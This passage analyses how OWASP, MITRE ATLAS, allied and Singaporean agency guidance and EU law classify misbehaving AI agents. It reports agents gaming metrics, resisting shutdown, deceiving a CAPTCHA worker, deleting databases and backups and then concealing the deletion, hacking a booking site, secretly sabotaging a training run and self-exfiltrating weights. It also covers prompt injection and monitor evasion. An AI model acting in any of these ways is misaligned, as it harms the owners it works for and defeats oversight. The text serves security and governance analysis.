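NIST has not yet published its controls for agents, and many security teams already work from lists kept by OWASP and MITRE, two organisations outside government. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a volunteer community best known for ranking the ten most serious risks to web applications. MITRE is a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government.

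Neither OWASP nor MITRE can issue binding rules, but officials use their work. CISA's incident form describes attacks in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK. OWASP's influence comes more through the people involved, as *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides on NIST's website, shows. Sotiropoulos co-leads OWASP's work on agents and also wrote the implementation guide for the UK government's code of practice on AI cyber security, which is now part of a standard from the European body ETSI. NIST and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre took part in the consultation on OWASP's list for agents, and Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's catalogue of attacks, sat on its review board.

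### Ten risks, sorted by what goes wrong

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 specialists. Each entry describes a way an agent system can go wrong. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author sat on the review board, reproduces OWASP's definitions. Only some of them require an attacker.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Does the definition require an attacker? |
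|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Someone redirects the agent's goals or choices | Yes |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in an unsafe or unintended way | No |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Someone exploits the trust placed in an agent to gain access | Yes |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside supplier's tool, model or agent is malicious or altered | In effect |
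| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Someone gets the agent to run harmful code | Yes |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Someone plants false information in the agent's memory | Yes |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents exchange messages that others can intercept or forge | In effect |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads from agent to agent | No |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People trust an agent too much and make a harmful decision | No, a misaligned design is enough |
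| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose or its authorised scope | Unclear |

OWASP's entry on tool misuse applies when an agent stays within its privileges but "applies a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way". It therefore covers more of the hard cases than its name suggests, including the message in the calendar invitation and the over-eager deletion of emails. OWASP's list already had a category for failures in which nothing malfunctioned when Anthropic told NIST that existing frameworks had none.

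It is easy to miss, though, because OWASP illustrates the entry with an attack. Someone planted a destructive instruction in the code of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, and Amazon unknowingly shipped it to users. Sotiropoulos's slides also explain tool misuse mainly through attackers who influence which tool the agent picks.

### What "Rogue Agents" means

ASI10 has the opposite mismatch. OWASP defines rogue agents as "malicious or compromised AI agents" that stray from their purpose or exceed their authorisation, and that harm, deceive or live off the other agents and people around them. Taken literally, this definition excludes a model that is neither malicious nor compromised.

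Yet the examples include such models. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a security vendor's digest of the entry, lists agents that game the metrics set for them and agents that appear compliant while pursuing hidden objectives. In one scenario, an agent deletes production backups because this is the most effective way to cut costs. Nobody has compromised this agent, and it would be hard to call it malicious. It resembles the storage agent that did not fit any category in NIST's table of threat sources.

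One way to reconcile the definition with the examples is to apply "malicious" to the agent's conduct, regardless of who caused it. LatticeFlow's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, which turns the list into checks that a company can run, does roughly this. It describes agents that "become" malicious or compromised, and it includes goal drift and reward hacking among the ways they deviate. This reading fits an agent that schemes, but still doesn't fit one that is trying to save its owner money.

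OWASP's own people describe ASI10 more broadly than its definition does. Sotiropoulos's slides describe an agent that "becomes misaligned or compromised", and list behavioural drift as a cause alongside repeated injections and tampered components. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch announcement by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, sums up the entry as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and doesn't mention compromise. The sensible reading is that ASI10 covers both compromised and misaligned agents, and that its definition is badly worded.

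The wording matters because most people will read someone else's summary of the entry. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* uses the phrase "compromised or malicious agents", which also appears on the overview slide in Sotiropoulos's own deck. Tenable (2025) refers to compromised agents "that exhibit misalignment", which presents misalignment as a symptom of an attack. A security team that learned the category from either summary would start an investigation by looking for an intruder, and might lose time if the model itself was the source.

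### From two entries to one

OWASP once kept the two meanings separate. *Agentic AI* (2025), its longer catalogue of threats, first published that February, has one entry for "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors" and another for "Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems". The rogue agents in the second entry are malicious or compromised, either because an adversary introduced them or because someone tampered with a component.

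The misalignment entry comes closer to naming the model as a threat source than anything in NIST's security documents of 2024 and 2025. According to the catalogue's summary table, the threat arises when agents develop misaligned strategies "without direct malicious input", and it differs from hallucination because the behaviour comes from the model's reasoning, not from random error. The harms extend beyond damage to data to fraud, illicit purchases and reputational damage.

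But in the catalogue's fuller description of the same threat, the behaviour occurs when "attackers exploit prompt injection vulnerabilities or AI's tendency to bypass constraints". Yet none of the five scenarios that follow involves an attacker. In one, a trading agent breaks its rules to meet a profit target. In another, an agent tampers with availability targets to avoid a shutdown. In a third, an agent claims to have a vision impairment so that a hired human will solve a CAPTCHA for it.

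The evidence behind these scenarios is uneven. In one of them, a military drone treats its operator's abort command as an obstacle. This repeats a story told by a US Air Force officer, who later described it as a thought experiment.

In the Top 10, ASI10 has the name and most of the wording of the old entry on rogue agents, and much of the content of the old entry on misalignment. The older rogue agents entry was about groups of agents, but ASI10 also covers a single agent working with people. The new definition omits the phrase about malicious input and puts less weight on how the problem began. PointGuard AI explains that ASI10 concerns an agent's behaviour once it has diverged, and that an injection or a tampered component "can initiate the drift", though other causes could too.

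The remedies changed as well. For misaligned behaviour, the catalogue starts with training models to refuse harmful tasks, and continues with human confirmation of risky actions and tests for deception. LatticeFlow groups the controls for ASI10 under five headings:

- tamper-proof logs of what agents do
- isolation of agents in separate zones
- monitoring, partly by other agents
- a quick means of switching an agent off and cancelling its credentials
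- a signed identity for each agent, with a declaration of the tools and goals expected of it

All five measures work from outside the model, so they suit companies that rent a model and cannot retrain it. Most would help against a hijacked agent as much as a misaligned one. Unlike Anthropic's retraining, however, none of the five would change the model's tendencies.

OWASP's categories are still unsettled, and one incident has been classified in two different ways. In 2025 an autonomous coding agent from Replit deleted a live database and then produced false results that hid the deletion. Sotiropoulos and colleagues present this as the example of a rogue agent. They released the Top 10 together with an updated edition of the catalogue, which lists the same incident under supply chain attacks. OWASP defines these as attacks in which adversaries compromise upstream components, but the catalogue's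 account of the case mentions no adversary. The causes it lists are poor separation of test and live systems, tools that ran without isolation, and unvalidated prompts. The agent's mistake also differs between the two accounts. It hallucinated a fake database according to the catalogue, but invented a maintenance task according to Sotiropoulos's slides.

### How MITRE's ATLAS describes an attack

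MITRE's list for AI is ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). Like ATT&CK, it is organized into tactics and techniques. A tactic is an adversary's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system, and a technique is a way of achieving that goal. An analyst describes an incident by listing the techniques in the order the attacker used them.

Defenders can find where to intervene by mapping incidents onto ATLAS and comparing the attack paths. MITRE (2026) did this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight, to look for "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". If several attacks depend on the same technique, blocking it stops them all.

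Since version 5.0.0, ATLAS has also labelled each technique by the strength of the evidence for it, and the lowest label means that the technique has worked in a research setting (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). Similar labels in OWASP's catalogue would have distinguished the drone story from real events.

### An event with no adversary

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that an Australian man asked an AI assistant to book a place in a sold-out fitness class and that this led to the country's first known autonomous AI hack. Suppose the assistant got in through a flaw in the booking website, and an analyst has to record the event in MITRE's form.

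1. The analyst starts with the system under attack. ATLAS deals with attacks on AI systems, but here the AI system did the hacking and the target was an ordinary website. The analyst can switch to ATT&CK, which covers ordinary systems.
2. The next task is to list the techniques. This goes well, because exploiting a flaw in a public website is a familiar technique that looks the same whoever uses it.
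3. Each technique then needs a tactic, which means saying what the adversary was trying to achieve. Entering through a flaw normally counts as gaining initial access for an attack. The man wanted an exercise class, and the assistant was trying to get one.
4. The sequence ends with the impact, which the guide *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) explains as "achieving the attacker's objective". The analyst now has to say who the attacker was. The man never asked for a break-in. The website's owner was the victim. That leaves the assistant, and naming it means deciding that a piece of software can be an adversary.
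5. Finally, the analyst looks for a chokepoint. Repairing the flaw is worthwhile in any case, but a list of techniques that human attackers rely on is a poor guide to what an assistant with a different errand will try next.

The Replit deletion fits even less well. The agent already had access and exploited no flaw, so the record would contain only one step, the destruction of data.

An analyst could treat the model as the adversary, which would work for Gemini's concealed sabotage in the simulated laboratory. The form can therefore describe some of what an uncompromised model does. But the analyst has to decide whether the model is an actor before filling in the form, and for the fitness class that question is disputed.

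MITRE does not appear to have added the model itself as a threat source in 2026. The February version of ATLAS added techniques for use against agents, such as impersonating an agent's tools and planting instructions that spread through a group of agents. In April, Thoughtworks (2026) still described ATLAS as a knowledge base of "adversarial tactics and techniques", and Arpashree, in *MITRE ATLAS for Agentic AI*, used almost the same words later in the year. The attack simulations that MITRE (2026) reported in May began with prompt injection against company chatbots. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK's October release added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, all classified as adversary activity. These additions make the lists more useful against people who attack agents or attack with them, but none covers an agent that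 nobody is attacking or directing.

### What each method gives up

Sorting a list by what goes wrong does not require deciding whether the model is an actor. ASI10 can therefore cover a scheming model, a drifting one and a hijacked one in the same way. *Rogue agents*, a training course from the software security company Snyk, illustrates the category with a case from long before AI agents. In 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital left one server running old code, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Every trade was valid and authorised, and there was no attacker. One can record that the trading program stopped doing its job without asking whether it had intentions.

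There is still a good argument for keeping adversaries at the centre. Attackers repeat what works, so a record of their methods helps to predict the next attack. Most recorded failures also involve attackers, as Help Net Security reports in *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, its article on OWASP's 2026 review of agent security. But the records may undercount rogue-agent incidents, which the security firm Zealynx says are harder to label because the cause often looks like "bad product behavior". A company that files such an event as a software bug will probably never report it as a security incident, so nobody knows how large any undercount is.

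OWASP's method postpones the question of cause, which is a weakness because someone has to answer it before the agent is used again. Snyk's main example is a fictional agent that indexes company documents. After reading a planted memo, it gradually starts to treat popularity as relevance and stops surfacing security warnings, which few people open. An agent could develop the same habit without a memo if its owner gave it a poorly chosen measure of engagement to pursue. Both agents would be rogue under ASI10, and their logs might look alike. If a memo caused the problem, the company has to find it and clear its influence from the agent's memory. If the cause was the engagement measure, a restored copy of the agent would drift again until someone changed the measure.

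Snyk advises companies to preserve a suspect agent's memory, recent tool calls and working context when they shut it down, because otherwise they may be unable to tell whether it drifted or was compromised. An incident record based on OWASP's list would need a separate field for the threat source, with "unknown" as an allowed value.

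## The May 2026 guidance from six allied agencies, compared with Singapore's

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, released on 1 May 2026, is joint guidance from six government agencies in five allied countries. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States. The agencies recommend the OWASP and MITRE lists for identifying threats to an agent. Unlike MITRE, they also cover agents that misbehave without being attacked.

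### Five groups of risk

The guidance is for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, with separate advice for those who develop, sell or operate agents. The agencies urge organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Before automating a repetitive task, organisations should consider whether they could do less of it.

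The agencies sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with a scenario.

| Group | What can go wrong | Scenario | What starts the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | Someone takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's access | An attacker |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure, for example because the system checks permissions only at start-up | Someone takes over a scheduling component in a customer support system and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds | An attacker |
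| Behaviour | An agent acts unexpectedly, causes harm or becomes exploitable | An employee gets a software update agent to delete firewall logs | A malicious insider |
| Structural | Faults spread among connected agents and tools | Agents hand tasks back and forth until the system is strained, then accept each other's false outputs | A design flaw, though a malicious tool may make it worse |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Several agents process a payment, and nobody can tell which of them introduced a mistake | An error of unknown origin |

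Two of the five scenarios begin without an attacker, so the scheme does not require one. The agencies also do not limit the harm from an agent's behaviour to losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability, whereas CAISI did in its request for information.

### Misbehaviour without an attacker

Most of the guidance on behaviour concerns agents that nobody is manipulating. Under "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour", the agencies describe specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves its goal but defeats the purpose or creates a security weakness. In their example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because installing them would mean rebooting. Elsewhere, the agencies give a nearly identical instruction, "minimise downtime for this server", as an example of a measurable goal. An operator could therefore give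 an agent a clear, measurable goal and still find that it has disabled security updates.

The uptime example also shows why a security agency would care about a badly chosen goal. Skipping an update leaves a known flaw unpatched, and an intruder may use it months later, even though skipping the update does not by itself leak data or stop a server. In NIST's terms, the agent has created a vulnerability for another threat source to exploit.

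The agencies add that an agent may over-optimise, taking extreme or unsafe steps when nobody enforces clear limits, or may misread what a person wanted. The storage agent over-optimised when it deleted backups to cut a bill, and the agent in Anthropic's filing misread its user when it deleted too many emails.

The agencies write that agents can take actions "that humans would interpret as sycophantic or deceptive", wording that doesn't assume a motive. One cause they give is that designers optimise agents for key tests, so agents may learn to behave differently when a test seems to be under way. They state more firmly that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception. An agent might misreport its actions to avoid being shut down, or find a security flaw and hide it. The agencies cite no experiment for this, but Lynch and colleagues later recorded similar behaviour by Gemini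 3.1 Pro, which replaced a file and reported success.

Emergent capabilities are abilities that an agent's designers did not program or expect. The agencies warn that these capabilities make an agent hard to assess fully before deployment. Agents may also chain tools in unforeseen sequences that turn small errors into serious ones, and groups of agents may interact in unstable ways.

The rest of the behaviour section covers conduct that attackers cause through methods such as prompt injection, poisoned training data and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

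The section's only full scenario, however, also involves an attacker. An organisation lets an agent install patches on company devices and gives it wide access to their files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, although the insider is not in the privileged IT group. It obeys someone who has no right to give the order, rather than misreading the request or pursuing a goal of its own. The agencies elsewhere call this a "confused deputy" and treat it as a privilege risk. As with OWASP's entry on tool misuse, a reader who relied on the example would think the category narrower than it is.

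CISA's announcement (CISA, 2026) mentions "emergent behaviors" but not misaligned goals or deception. The NSA's summary is more detailed and includes goal misalignment, specification gaming and deceptive behaviour, according to Security on Screen's *NSA joins the ASD's ACSC and others to release guidance*.

### A risk without a named source

The agencies treat a model's behaviour as a risk without naming the model as a threat source or a vulnerability. They describe their scope as "threats to and vulnerabilities within agentic AI systems" and list risks from agents' behaviour separately. Their definition of behaviour risks fits both categories, because it covers agents that cause harm, as a threat source does, and agents that become exploitable, which makes them a vulnerability.

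The agencies apply terms that suggest a threat source, such as "rogue agent" and "insider threat", to compromised agents. Their entry on "rogue agents" describes an agent that spreads false information or bypasses controls after an attack such as credential theft or tampering with the model. They call an agent an insider threat only when a malicious actor is exploiting it. CISA has therefore signed a document that extends "insider threat" beyond people, but not as far as Mallah's "synthetic insider", which needs no attacker.

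Several of the recommended measures nevertheless allow for an agent that works against its operator:

- isolate agents so that they cannot write to the logs
- check agents' reports against system logs, using several independent monitors
- flag any gap between what an agent says it intends and what it does
- compare an agent's current objectives with the approved ones before it acts
- test how well an agent can get past monitors, guardrails and human approval

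These measures would also help against a hijacked agent, but the agencies do not limit them to agents under attack. They also advise developers to test for specification gaming and to include security constraints alongside performance goals during training, which would help even if no one attacked the agent.

These precautions apply whatever starts the harm, so leaving the source unnamed matters mainly after an incident. The agencies advise organisations to prepare incident response procedures for "agent compromise" and to track "malicious actors and techniques". If an uncompromised agent deletes backups, a response team following this advice has no procedure for it. Other parts of the guidance would help, since they recommend automatically limiting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly and having a way to return to an earlier version. But a record of malicious actors would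 not include the agent, so another organisation using the same model would learn nothing from that record.

The agencies' view of how failures arise partly supports leaving the threat source unspecified. They argue that security risks often emerge from interactions among models, people, tools and safeguards, so examining each component separately is not enough. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis for finding dangerous interactions in a planned or working system, and Causal Analysis using System Theory for finding the root causes of an incident across the whole system. An investigator using the second method on the deletion of the backups would examine the order to cut costs, the permission to delete and the missing approval step as well as the model, but would still need to record the model's part separately.

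### The calendar invitation under this guidance

The guidance covers Anthropic's calendar invitation case, but not under excessive privilege. The agencies' example of excessive privilege is a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who made the request. The agent in Anthropic's case had only the calendar access its job required, and it used its permission to edit its user's calendar to pass on a message.

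The case fits better under unintended behaviour, because the agent pursued its objective in a way nobody had anticipated. It is not clearly specification gaming as the agencies define it, since the message served the purpose of the task, but the agent did get around somebody's decision to withhold email. The agencies' broader wording covers this without requiring an attacker or any loss of data.

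The agencies' measures would be less reliable at preventing it. They consider agents suitable for low-risk work, and managing a calendar looks like such work. They want human approval where an error would be serious, as when an agent resets a system or deletes critical records, but few operators would require it for a calendar edit. Monitoring for a gap between an agent's intentions and actions would not catch an agent that said openly what it was doing. The agencies also recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules, but these, like an agency's security policy, would help only if they covered more than email.

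One measure that would probably work is the agencies' advice that developers define explicit control flows, which limit an agent to authorised objectives and actions. An agent that could change only a meeting's time and guest list could not write a note in the description, but it also could not add an agenda unless someone had allowed for that. The agencies accept such limitations. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

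Anthropic gives more weight to efficiency. It argues that if a person has to approve every action, much of the benefit disappears and the person might as well do the task. It prefers people to set the direction, review the results and intervene when something goes wrong. The agencies do not ask for approval of every action either, but they want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. This is a weakness in the case of the calendar invitation, because the operator did not foresee the problem. An agent that noticed the missing email permission and asked its user would have been a better safeguard. But the agencies' rule is safer if the agent has a goal of its own, because it may then have a reason not to ask.

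### Australia applies the guidance to a real case

On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice applying the May guidance to the case.

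The notice classifies the case under goal misalignment and unintended behaviour, and describes specification gaming. An analyst using MITRE's form would have had to decide who the adversary was, but the Directorate could use its own category without naming one.

It advised individuals to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a person review and approve their actions, particularly where other people or outside services are involved. Approval might have saved the other customer's place. The limit on tasks would probably not have helped, because booking an exercise class is a low-risk task and the danger came from what the assistant could access and change while doing it.

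The Directorate also advised organisations that run online services to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses quickly and at scale. The advice therefore also covers potential victims such as the gym, which had not deployed the agent and had no control over its permissions.

### Singapore's addendum

Singapore did not co-author the May guidance but has published its own, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), through the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore. The current version dates from 17 June 2026, after a public consultation from 22 October to 31 December 2025. It is an addendum to the agency's 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems and advises the owners of such systems.

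The six allied agencies group risks mainly by type of problem, whereas the Singapore agency starts from what an agent can do. An agent's owner can map the steps of its work, identify the risks at each step and choose controls for the relevant stage of development. The Singapore agency illustrates this approach with coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection.

The agency's announcement says the map can reveal "where threat actors could potentially exploit vulnerabilities". It mentions no threat source other than attackers, and does not refer to misaligned goals, specification gaming or deception. But it gives attackers only as an example, so it does not rule out other causes, and an owner could use the same map to look for them. The agency also wrote *Securing Agentic AI: A Discussion Paper* with the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. The paper's summary similarly describes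 the task as protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability while attackers exploit agents' autonomy.

How much the owner finds depends on what they ask about each step. A map of the calendar agent's work would include a step where it can edit text that another person will read. An owner looking for attackers might well notice that a hijacked agent could leak data this way. But if the agent reads only material from trusted colleagues, the owner may conclude that no attacker can reach it and leave the step as it is. An owner who asks what the agent itself might do would see that it could use the step to send messages, whoever wrote the material it reads.

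The May guidance is therefore more explicit about uncompromised models than Singapore's announcement. The advantage of Singapore's method is that it requires an owner to examine a particular agent step by step. The six agencies' description of unintended behaviour is accurate but general, so an owner could agree with all of it and still overlook the calendar.

### Advising on a risk without power over it

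The May guidance is not binding, and in a disclaimer the agencies describe it as general material and accept no responsibility for losses from relying on it. They could therefore discuss deceptive agents without defining exactly when an agent's behaviour counts as an incident. An agency with the power to make organisations report incidents or hand over records would need such a definition, because organisations have to know when those duties apply.

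Singapore has both kinds of instrument. Its Cybersecurity Act defines a cybersecurity incident as an act or activity "carried out without lawful authority" on or through a computer system that jeopardises or adversely affects its cybersecurity. The Act defines cybersecurity as protection from "unauthorised access or attack", which keeps systems available and preserves the integrity and confidentiality of information. If an agent uses a valid permission, whether it acted without lawful authority is open to dispute, as it is under US law. Unlike FISMA, Singapore's definition does not include a breach of security policy as an alternative basis for an incident.

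Considerable powers depend on this definition. Owners of critical information infrastructure, meaning computer systems the government has designated as essential, must notify the Commissioner of Cybersecurity of certain incidents, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The Commissioner can also investigate threats and incidents. The copy of the Act on LawPlayer sets a penalty of up to $5,000 or six months in prison for refusing, without reasonable excuse, to give an investigating officer information, and, in serious cases, up to $25,000, two years in prison or both for failing to comply with certain directions.

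If the storage agent worked for the owner of one of these systems and deleted that system's backups, the Singapore agency could advise the owner on how to prevent a repetition, whatever the cause. Whether the owner had to report the deletion would depend partly on whether the agent had lawful authority to delete the files. Revising the addendum to cover misaligned goals would improve the agency's advice but would not change whether the owner had to report the deletion.

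The UK separates cyber security advice from regulation. The National Cyber Security Centre, which co-authored the May guidance, has stressed that it is not a regulator and has no interest in enforcement, according to Slaughter and May's *NCSC insights into what the CSRB means for the UK's critical suppliers*. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would keep this separation. Regulated organisations would notify their regulator within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, with a copy to the centre, and provide a fuller report after 72 hours, according to *Incident reporting*, a UK government factsheet on the Bill.

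The centre would thus learn about more incidents without becoming an enforcer. The factsheet describes the organisations that need support as victims of cyber attacks, which poorly fits a company whose own agent caused the damage. The Bill's definitions, not the factsheet, will determine whether such a company has to report, and they are not yet law. According to NCC Group's *What the Cyber Security & Resilience Bill means for organisations today*, the Bill is still before the House of Lords and is expected to become law in early 2027. Slaughter and May expect compliance deadlines to slip into 2028.

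CISA has stronger powers than the British centre. Under US statute, federal agencies must report incidents to it, and its parent department can issue binding directives. The May guidance gave CISA no new powers, and its advice on deceptive agents does not create a new duty for private companies to report them.

Richard Horne, who heads the British centre, regards its lack of enforcement powers as a strength. This is plausible when an organisation's own agent causes harm, because a company embarrassed about giving an agent too much freedom may speak more openly to an adviser who cannot punish it. But the adviser hears only what people choose to share. The six agencies ask developers and governments to pool information on threats to agents and share the results of their evaluations, but cannot require them to do so. In its notice on the gym booking, the Australian Signals Directorate attributed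 the facts to ABC News and did not mention any investigation of its own.

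## European Union law, which uses more than one threat model

European Union laws differ on whether harm requires an attacker. The cybersecurity requirement in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, mainly concerns outsiders who tamper with a system. A code of practice that supports the Act names the model itself as a possible source of harm. The EU's general cybersecurity laws define threats and incidents by their effects, without mentioning attackers or models. An agent's conduct can therefore fall under one of these texts but not another, and a different body responds under each.

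### Outsiders in Article 15

The AI Act places some of its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" (quoted from the European Commission's online edition, *Article 15*). The quoted requirement does not cover a system that goes wrong on its own, because the system is not a third party to itself.

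The more natural reading of the rest of paragraph 5 is that it covers weaknesses somebody could exploit, though it might also cover a misaligned model. It lists the AI-specific problems that providers must address where appropriate: data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws". A lawyer could argue that a misaligned objective is a model flaw, since a flaw does not need an attacker. But the list describes vulnerabilities, and the paragraph begins with outsiders who exploit them. The European Commission's non-binding summary also describes the cybersecurity measures as preventing cyber-attacks.

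Paragraph 4, on robustness, has no such limit. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", whether these arise in the system or its surroundings. That would cover an agent that gives different answers to identical requests, like the airline agent in Princeton University's filing, if it were part of a high-risk system. Article 15 therefore covers some harm without an attacker, but classes it as a robustness problem.

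Suppose the agent in Anthropic's calendar example arranges interviews as part of a high-risk recruitment system. When it uses an invitation to pass on a message, no outsider has altered anything, so the cybersecurity requirement does not apply. The robustness requirement applies only if the message counts as an error, a fault or an inconsistency, and an agent that uses the same workaround every time because it works is not being inconsistent.

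Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet, because the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties shortly before they were due to begin. The National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, will do much of the enforcement. The amendment gives a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most advanced models, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

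### The threats in ETSI's standard

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) gives engineers more detail. ETSI adopted this European standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Its 13 principles cover a model from design to disposal.

The threats it names are attacks or ways of making attacks easier. The introduction mentions data poisoning, indirect prompt injection and "model obfuscation", which ETSI does not define. The section on threat modelling adds two attacks on privacy. In model inversion, an attacker infers sensitive training data from a model's outputs, and in membership inference, an attacker works out whether a record was in the training data. No entry covers specification gaming or misaligned objectives.

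The standard's origin helps to explain this. It grew out of a British code of practice, and the UK government set out the scope of that work in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. The government focused on security risks to AI and set aside both safety and "the cyber security risks that stem from AI", which include the risk of an agent harming its owner's systems.

Several of ETSI's requirements would still help with such an agent. Developers and operators must design systems to withstand failures and unexpected inputs as well as attacks. They must also assess the risk of any permission the AI system holds on other systems, and grant only the permissions its function requires. A careful assessor might notice, for example, that an agent allowed to edit a calendar invitation can also use it to write to people.

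ETSI comes closest to addressing the model's own conduct in its advice on monitoring. It says operators "should" examine their logs for unexpected behaviour, which is weaker than the "shall" it uses for permissions. It suggests two causes of such behaviour, data poisoning and data drift (a gradual change in the data a system encounters). Neither explains why an agent with sound data would delete backups, but an operator who followed the advice could still discover the deletion.

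### The model as a source of risk in the Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which developers can build into many products. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are specific to the models' most powerful capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. Its chairs and vice-chairs said they had drafted it for about 5 to 15 companies, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

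Every company that signs the chapter must assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It can arise without an attacker, since they write that it may emerge from misalignment with human intent or values, deception, resistance to having goals changed, or power-seeking, among other causes.

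They also list what they call sources of systemic risk, and one group consists of a model's propensities, meaning its tendencies to behave in certain ways. The ten entries range from ordinary failings to the behaviour that worries Mallah:

- misalignment with human intent, or with human values
- a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, or to invent facts
- discriminatory bias and unreliable performance
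- "lawlessness", or acting without reasonable regard for legal duties or for other people's protected interests
- harmful resistance to changes in its goals, or power-seeking
- collusion, poor coordination or conflict with other AI systems

The last line could cover the agents in Hayum and colleagues' example that exhaust a shared resource.

"Risk source" is a broader term than NIST's "threat source". Samwald and colleagues define it as a factor that might give rise to systemic risk, alone or in combination with others. Their other groups of risk sources include access to tools, weak infrastructure security and vulnerability to theft, which NIST would call conditions or vulnerabilities. Being listed as a risk source therefore does not by itself make the model a threat source. But under this definition, a propensity can be enough on its own to give rise to systemic risk, without anyone exploiting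 it.

### A model as an insider

The chapter's security rules are more explicit. Companies must state which "threat actors" their protection is meant to stop, and these must include insiders. Samwald and colleagues define insider threats as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources, and also include accidental leaks of a model. One of their examples is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that training produces) out of secure storage. An appendix adds sabotage by models. CISA's definition, by contrast, counts only people as insiders.

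Gemini 3.1 Pro's file swap in the simulated laboratory fits this category well, because the model secretly defeated an approved change to a training run. The storage agent does not fit, because it did nothing hostile. The category also protects only a company's models. The security commitment covers unauthorised release, access and theft, and the insider measures extend to sabotage of the models' training and use. An agent that sabotages a customer's accounts would have to come under the broader rules on systemic risk.

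The chapter's countermeasures are narrower than its definition of the threat. Against self-exfiltration, it sensibly requires companies to run models in sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. Against sabotage, it lists checking training data for signs of tampering. That check would expose a zero-filled file only if it included the file, and it would miss a model that quietly wrote worse code or misreported a result. A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same objective, but the chapter offers little guidance on what would work against sabotage that doesn't involve tampering with data.

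Elsewhere, the chapter accounts for the possibility that a model may work against its testers. Evaluators must use methods that reduce the risk of a model deceiving them during tests, for example by deliberately underperforming. Samwald and colleagues define deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, which an evaluator can assess without deciding what the model intends.

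The calendar agent's workaround could count as misalignment with human intent, depending on whose intent is meant. The chapter helps somewhat here, because companies must tell the AI Office how they intend a model to behave, including how it should rank conflicting instructions. One note to a colleague is not a systemic risk, but a widespread tendency to get around restrictions might be, and a company that found one in testing would have a reason to investigate it before anyone suffered serious harm.

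Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that companies that do not sign must show compliance by other means. The underlying duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Enforcement starts one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority. The AI Office can therefore enforce the rules against a model released this autumn. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, ask a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines.

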